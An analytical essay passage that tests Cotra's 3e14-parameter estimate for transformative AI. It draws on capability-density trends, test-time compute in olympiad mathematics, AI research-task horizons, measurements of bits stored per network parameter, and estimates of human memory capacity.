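*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures the trend using capability density, which is the size of a reference model that performs equally well divided by the model's actual size. A model with 10 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 30 billion has a density of 3. Under the usual scaling law, prediction error equals A × N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. The paper argues that developers keep raising α through better data, algorithms and network designs, so that a model of a given size makes fewer errors. According to the restatement in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), Tsinghua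 University researchers fitted the trend to 29 open base models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. Other descriptions, including Li's, round this to 3.5 months.

One pair of models in the Codeforces table fits the law. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 matched its rating in March 2026 with a quarter of the parameters, which is two halvings in seven months. A single pair chosen after the fact proves little, however, and the law can't hold over long periods or for every ability. A doubling every 3.5 months since GPT-3 in mid-2020 would mean about 21 doublings by August 2026, so a model with fewer than 100,000 parameters could do everything GPT-3 did, which nobody has come close to showing.

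The main criticism comes from Li, whose test found that newer models recall almost no more obscure facts than older models of the same size. He accepts that density rose for reasoning, but he argues that developers learned to use the parameters that hold procedures and language more efficiently, and did not learn to store facts in less space. Nemotron-Cascade 2's scores fit that explanation, since the model is strongest in mathematics and programming and weaker on tests of knowledge. Yang and colleagues themselves recommend including more knowledge in pretraining.

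### Thinking as a substitute for size

SU-01 scored 21 points on IMO 2025, a bronze medal, and 15 on the USAMO when it answered directly. It reached 35 on both only with repeated drafting, checking and revision. Its first drafts had a median length of 106,000 tokens, and its checks a median of 28,700. Better procedures can matter as much as better models. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a procedure that more than doubled the expert-graded proof score of an earlier one using the same base model, at about a tenth of the cost.

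Running a model more than once also helps. In a forum post, louismegatron estimated that Chinese open models, run twice, match leading American ones on METR's tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 30% chance becomes 51% with two tries. In practice, this requires a way to tell which attempt worked, and attempts by one model are rarely independent.

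One objection is that these systems only look small, because they make up for having fewer parameters by using more computation when they run. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, cautions that a person's time limit and a model's token budget are not directly comparable. For example, Moshkov and colleagues report that Nemotron 3 Ultra generated 2.31 billion tokens and used 4,800 GPU-hours during the contest. A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need about 15 years to read that much.

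1. With 55 billion active parameters and two FLOP for each, one token takes 1.1e11 FLOP.
2. The 2.31 billion tokens therefore took about 2.5e20 FLOP.
3. A contestant's brain works for nine hours, or 32,400 seconds. At Carlsmith's central 1e15 FLOP per second, that is 3.2e19 FLOP.
4. At the 1e16 per subjective second that Cotra assumed for a transformative model, it is 3.2e20.

The model used about eight times as much computation as a brain would, and slightly less than Cotra's model would have. These figures are close partly by luck, since Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude.

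The smaller models seem to use less compute, but not 10,000 times less. By default, Nemotron-Cascade 2's procedure runs for up to eight rounds. In each round it writes 128 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times, which takes about 8,300 model calls. If its texts are as long as SU-01's, one round takes about 1.5e18 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second would perform in 25 minutes. A contestant has an average of an hour and a half per problem.

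These results are therefore strong evidence that olympiad mathematics does not need 3e14 parameters, but hardly any evidence that it needs much less computation than a brain uses. This matters for the forecast because Cotra's parameter count assumes a network that runs only a few times a second, while current systems run a small network millions of times.

Extra computation also has limits. Nemotron 3 Ultra's four complete proofs, worth 28 points, passed its internal checks within 76 minutes. Its answers to the other two problems were ready within 100 minutes and earned one point each, which brought the total to 30, one above the gold line. The rest of each session added nothing. The checking models overestimated the total by about two points because they gave too much credit for those two answers. After the contest, the team let the search continue, and at 8 hours and 25 minutes it found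 a better answer to problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 of 7 points. Repeated attempts help only as far as a model can recognise a good answer, which is often difficult outside mathematics and programming.

### Examinations and jobs

Olympiad problems are fully stated and have a clear standard for success. Lee notes that work tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people, that their goals shift, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did them well. The best evidence on less clearly defined work comes from AI research, where AI companies have records and an interest in measuring performance.

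OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

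By METR's definition, OpenAI's 50% horizon on its own work is near two to four hours, while the best benchmark horizon is at least 16 hours. Naam's main argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is about this gap. He adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predict. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because OpenAI's figures rely on estimates of human times and success. Longer horizons on benchmarks are not surprising, since benchmark builders favour tasks that a program can mark.

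METR has started to test models on longer and more open-ended tasks, which it added in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports two of the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article mentions a heavily redacted METR study which suggests that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, so models with weak judgement can still be very useful to people who supply their own.

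According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up a small language model's training in a public competition where volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. Human contributors put in roughly $2,500 worth of effort for each 1% gain. With budgets of up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas usable, though many weren't very original.

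It is hard to say whether size explains these weaknesses. Larger models did somewhat better on research-style science questions in the results of Li and colleagues. SU-01 scored 11.7%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 15.0% and GPT-5.5, with an estimated 1.5e12 to 1.5e13 parameters, 36.7%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 13.3%, and other models of SU-01's size ranged from 0 to 10%. Another plausible explanation is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to compute for a proof or a program but hard to compute for the choice of a research direction. If that is the cause, a model with 3e14 parameters trained in the same way would have the same weaknesses.

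There is less evidence on ordinary office work, which none of these tests measures directly. Cotra guessed in 2020 that models trained on short tasks could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service, scheduling and copy-editing. She did not think that would be transformative, so success at these jobs would be weak evidence about the size of model needed for transformative AI, which her forecast was about.

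### Learning, seeing and moving

Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, but was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that uses language. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft*, trained for the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while a professional player needs a few years. SU-01 and its relatives don't show such efficiency, because they trained on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, many more than any contestant studies.

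In her forecast, however, this requirement increases the amount of training, not the parameter count. She guessed that a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person would need to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3e9 parameters, and would cost about $200 million to train. A model of 3e14 parameters might still learn faster than a small one, but she gave no specific reason to expect this.

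Brains also see, hear and move, so a last objection is that a fair comparison would count only the part that reasons. Sight seems to need few extra parameters. Kimi K2.6 handles both images and text with 1e12 parameters. *P1-VL* reports on two models with 3e10 parameters each, and the one that also reads diagrams won nine physics golds, while the text-only one won eight. None of the tests here involves controlling a body.

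Leaving out those functions would narrow the gap but not close it. If only a tenth of the cortex's 1e14 to 5e14 synapses did the kind of work a language model does, there would still be 1e13 to 5e13 of them, 4 to 18 times as many as Kimi K3 has parameters and at least 300 times as many as SU-01 has.

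## How many bits of knowledge a parameter can hold

Li's test of obscure facts assumes that a parameter can hold only a few bits, so a model has to be larger to know more. Since 2024, four research groups have tried to measure this limit by training small networks on data whose content they could count. Under good conditions, the measured limit is about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. One group claims that capacity grows much faster than the usual rule allows, but that claim depends on which parameters one counts.

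### What the experiments measure

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits, and picking one of 1,024 takes ten. In general, picking one of M equally likely options takes log₂(M) bits.

Suppose a researcher assigns each of three people to one of four towns at random. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible lists. A network that can learn any of them needs at least 64 different settings of its parameters, and telling 64 settings apart takes 6 bits, or two per person. With N people and M towns, the minimum is N × log₂(M) bits. A better design can't lower this minimum, because knowing one person's town doesn't help predict another's. Real facts are often partly predictable. Someone with a Norwegian surname is more likely to live in Oslo than in Lima, and a network can use such patterns to store less. Most of the experiments therefore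 use random facts.

Suppose a network must learn which of 1,024 towns each of 1,000 people lives in. That takes 10 bits per person, or 10,000 bits in all. A researcher can measure capacity by training networks of different sizes and finding the smallest one that gets every town right. If it has 5,000 parameters, it holds 2 bits per parameter. With each parameter stored in 16 bits, 625 parameters could in principle hold the same information, so the trained network uses an eighth of its memory for facts.

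Partial knowledge counts too. If the network gives the right town a probability of 1/4, it is missing log₂(4) = 2 of the 10 bits and has learned the other 8.

### Invented biographies: about 2 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this approach on biographies of invented people. (Yuanzhi Li is a different researcher from the Li who designed the knowledge test.) A program drew each person's details at random:

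| Detail | Options | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city. If 10 million names occur out of 160 million possible ones, knowing which ones occur adds about log₂(16) = 4 bits per name. In total, ten million biographies hold about 5.2e8 bits.

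The program turned these details into short paragraphs, choosing among 50 sentence patterns for each detail and shuffling the order, so the same facts rarely appeared in the same words. The researchers then trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters, showing each network every person's biography about 1,000 times. For every size of data set, the best networks held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. A network with one parameter for every 1.8 bits learned almost everything, which works out to about 290 million parameters for the 10 million biographies.

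When each person appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li call these appearances exposures, to distinguish them from passes over the data. One pass over Wikipedia might expose a network to the capital of the United States 1,000 times but to the founding year of a village museum only once or twice.

The 2-bit figure held under most changes to the network. The designs behind Meta's Llama and Mistral's models also reached 2 bits per parameter, as did a version with no feed-forward layers, where many researchers think networks mainly store facts. At 100 exposures, though, the GPT-2 design stored about 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs.

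The networks could also answer questions using most of what they had stored. The researchers trained them further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", and tested them on the other half. Accuracy dropped noticeably only in networks filled to the limit, where it was lower than on the original text by a factor of about 1.2.

Two further experiments matter for today's models:

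- **Rounding.** Developers often round the parameters of a finished model to save memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 cost almost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. The researchers suggest that developers who want good 4-bit models may have to take the rounding into account during training.
- **Mixtures of experts.** A network with 32 experts in each layer used less than a tenth of its parameters for any one token. Per total parameter, it held only 1.3 times less than a dense network after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times less after 100.

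The second result fits Li's finding that total size predicts a model's knowledge better than active size does.

### Random strings: about 3.6 bits

A model that gives the right value for 2 to the power of 100 may have memorised it or worked it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) count information about particular training texts as memorisation only if a model could not get it from general patterns. They call the rest generalisation.

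To measure capacity, the researchers trained networks on random strings, which left nothing to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token held 11 bits and a string 704. The networks had about 100,000 to 20 million parameters and were trained on increasing numbers of strings. Each network memorised small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total number of bits it memorised stopped rising. The researchers took that plateau as the network's capacity. One network with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings, or 3.7 bits per parameter. Across all the networks, the estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

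Numerical precision made little difference in this range. Networks with 16-bit parameters held 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and networks with 32-bit parameters held 3.83, so doubling the memory increased capacity by 9%. Together with the rounding experiment, this suggests that most of the digits in a 16-bit parameter add no capacity, and that a model's file size is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge it can hold.

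It isn't clear why this figure is higher than 2. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier estimate as one made by rounding parameters, but Allen-Zhu and Li got it from the prediction errors of 16-bit networks and used rounding as a separate test. The gap may come from the difference in tasks. A network that reads biographies also has to learn English sentences and recognize the same fact in many wordings, which the biography count doesn't include, while a network trained on random strings only has to store them. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to facts in ordinary text.

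Morris and colleagues also trained networks on real web pages. As they added more text, memorisation of particular passages rose until the network was full, then fell. Performance on new text began to improve at about the same point. One theory is that a full network has to share information between passages by finding patterns they have in common.

Most language models are trained on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that text.

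### A trillion parameters for Wikidata

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of bits. Each fact had three parts, such as "SpaceX", "chief executive" and "Elon Musk", and the network had to supply the third. Most of the facts came from a real table of 10 million Chinese companies, with entries such as founding date, registered capital and longitude. The researchers defined capacity as the largest number of facts a network could recall with at least 95% accuracy after a fixed number of training passes.

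Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters outside the embedding table, where the network looks up a row of numbers for each token it reads. A line fitted to networks with up to 39 million non-embedding parameters also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

They repeated the experiment with Wikidata, which held about 15 billion facts. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that a network would need about 1 trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, and 100 passes over the data to memorise all of it.

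The estimated network is 3,200 times the size of the largest one trained in the paper, and the estimate is probably too high. Capacity in the paper's experiments kept rising until about 1,000 passes over the training data. If a typical Wikidata answer contains 20 to 30 bits, enough to pick one item out of a million to a billion, then 67 parameters per fact is only 0.3 to 0.45 bits per parameter. The other experiments reached several times that density, so a well-trained network might fit Wikidata into 100 billion to 300 billion parameters.

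The researchers also found that a network may need extra capacity to recall the same fact in a different form. They taught a network which registration number belongs to each company, and also which company belongs to each number. Although the second set only reversed the first, the network recalled no more than when the reversed facts were about other companies. It seemed to store the two directions separately. Facts that follow from others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, gave a similar result. Only closely related facts about the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, took up less room together.

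### A claim that capacity grows exponentially

All these measurements support a linear rule, in which twice the parameters hold twice the facts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers found this rule partly because they trained their networks too little and tuned them too loosely. (The transformer is the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly all current language models.)

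They used random facts of the same three-part kind. With n entities and three relations, such as "capital of", each pair of an entity and a relation gets one random entity as its answer, which makes N = 3n facts of log₂(n) bits each. For each N from 45 to 49,920, they searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could recall every fact. The width, d, is how many numbers the network uses to represent one token. They tried many training settings for each data set and allowed up to 40,000 passes, 40 times as many as in the biography experiment.

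The width needed grew very slowly, from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit was logarithmic:

d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

The paper's main result is that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width. A statistical test rejected every other formula tried, including power laws, although the data up to 6,240 facts were not enough to distinguish between them. Outside the embedding table, a one-layer network of this design has 12d² + 15d parameters, where d is the width. At width 19, it has 4,617 parameters for 49,920 facts.

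However, 49,920 facts of 14 bits each make about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of the 4,617 parameters. A 16-bit or 32-bit number can't hold 152 bits, so most of the information has to be somewhere else. In this experiment every entity is a separate token with its own row of 19 trainable numbers in the embedding table. With 16,640 entities and three relations, the table has 16,643 × 19 = 316,217 parameters, or 99% of the total.

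| Facts | Width | Parameters outside the table | Parameters in the table | Bits per parameter, table left out | Bits per parameter, all counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 3.3 | 183 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 2,680 | 29,850 | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 152 | 2.18 |

The networks hold about 2.2 bits per parameter when every parameter is counted, almost the same as in the biography experiment. Basareh and colleagues report this count and find that formulas that level off fit it well, unlike formulas that keep rising.

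Adding one entity to the largest data set shows why. The entity brings three facts of 14 bits each, or 42 bits, and a row of 19 parameters, which works out to 2.2 bits per parameter. The width and the number of bits per fact both grow with the logarithm of N, so the number of bits per parameter changes little. If the fitted formula continued to hold as data sets grew, that number would fall slowly towards 1.6.

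The result therefore moves the storage into the embedding table and leaves the linear rule intact. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the mix, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The second mix leaves the table with only 192 rows, and the width needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting parameters in the same way as above gives the following:

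| Mix | Parameters outside the table | Parameters in the table | Bits per parameter, all counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,216 entities, 1 relation | 522 | 55,302 | 2.2 |
| 96 entities, 96 relations | 24,975 | 8,640 | 1.8 |

When the table is too small to hold the facts, the rest of the network has to be larger to hold them. Varying the depth gave a similar result. At width 8, the number of facts a network could memorise rose from 730 with one layer to 4,850 with 16, much less than in proportion to the number of layers. But when the table's parameters are counted too, networks of every depth tested held between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter.

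A large language model resembles the second mix more than the first. Its vocabulary is fixed at perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 tokens and most names take several tokens, so a new person or museum doesn't add a row to the table. The parameters outside the table have to store the new facts, and because each holds a fixed number of bits, their number must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues say they have not tested how the width grows when the table stays the same size.

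When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, as they say earlier researchers did, their networks needed to be far wider. Carefully tuned networks also used less room to store structured facts, such as relations that hold in both directions ("is a sibling of"), while loosely tuned networks did not. The separate storage of reversed facts that Lu and colleagues found may therefore be partly a training problem, although the two kinds of reversal are not quite the same.

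### What the theoretical bounds assume

Much smaller networks are possible in theory. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can memorise one label for each of N texts with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no transformer can do it with substantially fewer. By that rule, a million yes-or-no facts would take about 1,000 parameters, and a trillion would take about a million.

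The proof allows each parameter to be extremely precise. Each one needs about √N bits, so the million facts would require 1,000 parameters with 1,000 bits each. The total is still a million bits, one for each fact, and Kajitsuka and Sato note that no network could use substantially fewer. With ordinary 16-bit parameters, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to N again.

The proof also assumes that the vectors representing different tokens are at least a certain distance apart. Earlier work showed that without some such separation, a network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters, however precise each one is. The proof shows only that a suitable network exists, not that ordinary training would find it. Training 1,000-bit parameters by small adjustments would be hard, and ordinary processors have no built-in arithmetic for numbers that long.

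Basareh and colleagues found growth as the square of a logarithm, which is eventually slower than the √N in this bound. Their networks don't break the bound, because the count that grows this slowly leaves out the embedding table. Kajitsuka and Sato point out that such a table makes the number of parameters depend on the size of the vocabulary as well.

The width can stay so small partly because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, d. A few dozen dimensions are therefore enough to keep a huge number of entities distinct. But the network still has to store each entity's position, which takes d numbers per entity.

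### From parameters to gigabytes

A model's capacity in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits each can hold, divided by eight. GPT-3 has 1.75e11 parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter its capacity is 1.75e11 × 2 ÷ 8 = 4.4e10 bytes, or 44 gigabytes.

| Size | Total parameters | At 1 bit (100 exposures) | At 2 bits (1,000 exposures) | At 3.6 bits (random strings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
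| Nemotron-Cascade 2, SU-01 | 3e10 | 4 GB | 8 GB | 14 GB |
| GPT-3 | 1.75e11 | 22 GB | 44 GB | 79 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6e12 | 200 GB | 400 GB | 720 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8e12 | 350 GB | 700 GB | 1,260 GB |
| Cotra's central figure | 3e14 | 38,000 GB | 75,000 GB | 135,000 GB |

All of these models except GPT-3 are mixtures of experts, so they probably hold somewhat less than the figures given. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same 1.3-fold loss as in the biography experiment, it would hold about 310 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter.

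Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain about 20 billion words, which they believe hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. A model with 7 billion parameters could store that much. The estimate is rough because there is no agreed way to count the knowledge in a textbook. If it is even close, GPT-3 had room for about 25 times as much, and the smallest models in the table have room for four times as much.

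### Why a real model holds less

The experiments measure how much a network can store when almost all its training is devoted to storage. Morris and colleagues call their 3.6 bits per parameter a lower bound on capacity, because a better training method might fit in more. Capacity cannot exceed the total size of the parameters, which for GPT-3 at 16 bits each would be 350 gigabytes. But developers train language models under conditions much less suited to storage, and several things reduce the useful amount below the figures in the table.

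Most facts are rare, and one that appears five times on the internet will not get 1,000 exposures, or even 100. Lu and colleagues' networks could hardly memorise any set of facts accurately with fewer than about 35 passes.

Useless training text also reduces how much knowledge a network stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies they wanted a network to learn with others that appeared too seldom to learn, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the network had stored about 20 times less of their content than one trained without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it had stored 1.3 times less than the network with clean data had after 100. Marking every useful biography with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, and highly repetitive junk did no harm. Developers can therefore recover much of the loss by filtering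 or labelling their data, but outsiders rarely know how well they do it.

Later training can erase earlier facts. Lu and colleagues trained a network on book authors, and it recalled 76% of them. After they trained it further on the longitudes of companies, it recalled none of the authors. Mixing the topics throughout training prevents the most severe forgetting, but a fact that appears only early on may still disappear.

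Facts also share the parameters with everything else a model has to learn. When Lu and colleagues trained a network both on facts and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, it retained fewer of the facts than when trained on facts alone. Nobody knows what share of a model's parameters goes to other skills, such as writing software in a dozen programming languages.

These losses explain why a model can lack a fact it has room to store. At 67 parameters per fact, a model with 1.6e12 parameters could hold all of Wikidata with some space left over. But Li reports that even a model of that size can't reliably give both the field of a computer scientist whose work has 10 to 50 citations and one real detail about that work. The answer takes only a few dozen bits, so the model probably fails because the researcher's name appeared too few times in its training data.

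The results may also not hold for frontier models, because the experiments used much smaller networks. The largest network trained on biographies had 500 million parameters, and those trained on random strings were smaller still. GPT-3 has 350 times as many parameters as the largest biography network, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 3,200 times as many. Capacity grew linearly with parameter count over the range tested. The counting argument shows that it can't grow much faster in larger networks, but it could grow more slowly, for instance if very large networks are harder to fill.

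Finally, a count of bits does not measure how useful the information is. A random 30-digit serial number takes about 100 bits, more than twice as much as one of the invented biographies. The rules of long multiplication may take little more space than a few such numbers, yet they can be used to solve any multiplication problem. The gigabyte figures therefore estimate the most unrelated details a model can remember, but they are a poor measure of its capability.

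## What people store, and how large a model that would need

At about 2 bits per parameter, a model with Cotra's 3e14 parameters could store about 75 terabytes. It is unclear whether a person stores anything like that much, because estimates differ by four to six orders of magnitude. Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the bits each can hold gives about 5e14 bits, or roughly 60 terabytes. Estimates based on tests of what people learn range from 1e9 to 3e10 bits, which is less than 4 gigabytes.

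### Bits per synapse

Larger synapses are stronger, so researchers can estimate a synapse's strength from its size under an electron microscope. A synapse can hold more bits if the brain sets its size more precisely. A synapse that could only be weak or strong would hold one bit.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured how precisely activity sets the size of a synapse. They reconstructed a small block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, and looked for places where one axon touches the same dendrite twice. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of activity, so a precise learning mechanism should make them the same size. The team found 10 usable pairs and added 7 from two other rats. Within a pair, the standard deviation in spine head volume was typically 8.3% of the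 mean. It was 39% for spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites.

The rest is arithmetic:

1. The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
2. Given the 8.3% variation, two sizes must differ by about 17% before an ideal observer can tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception.
3. About 26 steps of 17% fit into a 60-fold range (log 60 ÷ log 1.17).
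4. Picking one of 26 levels takes log₂(26) = 4.7 bits.

A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 levels and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold matters little. The small sample is a bigger worry, since all 17 pairs come from one region in three rats. Bartol and colleagues treat 26 levels as a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines would make pairs look less alike than they are.

A later study of several mammals, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used a different method and found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine. It puts the capacity of the cortex at 1e12 to 1.5e12 bits per cubic centimetre, or 5e14 to 7.5e14 bits for a cortex of about half a litre. This total is no lower than the estimate based on 4.7 bits per synapse because it assumes about 2.5e14 synapses in the cortex, while the earlier estimate assumed 1e14 in the whole brain.

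*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach such a storage limit, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes. Synapses are also unreliable. Bartol and colleagues calculate that if a synapse releases its chemicals for only one spike in ten, it takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second, to average out the randomness to the precision they observed.

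A brain could also store information in which cells it connects, not only in the strength of its synapses. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 nearby cells, the choice of cell would hold about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's size. So 5e14 bits is neither a measurement of what the brain stores nor a strict upper limit.

### What people remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, measured memory from test scores, without reference to synapses. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that many of these tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted. Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen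 the material, to allow for lucky or intelligent guesses. He converted the difference to bits and divided it by study time.

Landauer found that people stored close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material. Someone awake for 16 hours a day over 70 years has about 1.5e9 waking seconds, which would give 3e9 bits before any forgetting. Landauer also estimated how much people forget, and his various methods gave totals around 1e9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

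Another of Landauer's methods used picture recognition and assumed that the brain files each picture under a random code. If the codes are too short, a new picture will often share its code with an old one, and the person will wrongly think it familiar. From the error rate, Landauer estimated that the codes must be 10 to 14 bits long. A much larger experiment in 2008 by Timothy Brady and colleagues gave 13.8 bits.

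Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an adult knows about English. For each part of the language, they calculated a learner's uncertainty before and after learning and took the difference:

| What the speaker learns | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
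| The sounds of the language | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| How each word sounds | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| What each word means | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | about 790,000 | about 12.5 million | about 41 million |

Word meanings make up 96% of Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess. They treat a meaning as a region in a space of 300 dimensions, and assume that learning a word provides about one bit in each dimension. For 40,000 words and idioms, that comes to 12 million bits. For their low estimate, they assume that children already have all 40,000 concepts and only need to match them to words, which takes log₂(40,000!) = 553,809 bits.

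The grammar figure counts the information needed to pick the correct structure for each of 111 textbook sentences from all the possible structures. It is so small that making it a thousand times larger would raise the total by only 6%. Mollica and Piantadosi leave out tone of voice, conversational habits, and which words tend to occur together. Language models train directly on the last of these.

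### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) sets a limit on lifetime learning based on how fast people can process information. It starts with a skilled typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second.

Other tasks give similar rates. Blindfolded speedcubers memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so a record holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits a second, and someone who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 5. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's table are 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50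 for recognising objects.

The figure counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would take in about 3e10 bits, a little under 4 gigabytes. At 45 bits a second, the top of the range for reading, the total would be about 18 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. They conclude that the brain's synapses have about 10,000 times as much capacity as a person ever needs.

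### The size of model these figures imply

Dividing each total by the measured capacity of a network, 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, gives the number of parameters needed to store that much information.

| Estimate | Bits | Parameters needed | Times below 3e14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of English | 1.25e7 | 3.5e6 to 6e6 | about 50 to 90 million |
| Landauer's lifetime memory | 1e9 | 3e8 to 5e8 | 600,000 to 1.1 million |
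| 10 bits a second for 1e9 seconds | 1e10 | 3e9 to 5e9 | 60,000 to 110,000 |
| 10 bits a second for 100 years | 3e10 | 8e9 to 1.5e10 | 20,000 to 36,000 |
| All synapses full | 5e14 | 1.4e14 to 2.5e14 | 1 to 2 |

The third row covers about 32 years, the same span as Cotra's lifetime anchor. SU-01, the 30-billion-parameter model with gold-medal olympiad scores, has at least six times as many parameters as that row requires, and GPT-3 has at least 35 times as many.

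The last row nearly reproduces Cotra's parameter figure because a synapse and a parameter each hold a few bits. It is therefore reasonable to treat them as equivalent, at least for storage. If the 3e14 figure is too high as a measure of what people know, that is because their knowledge fills only a small fraction of their synapses' capacity.

These sizes are minimums, and a working model can need many more parameters. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, at least 19 times the number in the row for English, and its English was much worse than an adult's. Multiplying the third row by ten, a generous allowance for language skill and for the losses found in the storage experiments, gives 3e10 to 5e10 parameters. That is still at least 6,000 times smaller than 3e14.

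### Skills that recall tests miss

Landauer's tests covered things people could recognise or report, and Merkle notes that they did not measure how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a similar objection to the figure of 10 bits a second in the New York Times (2024), saying that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk.

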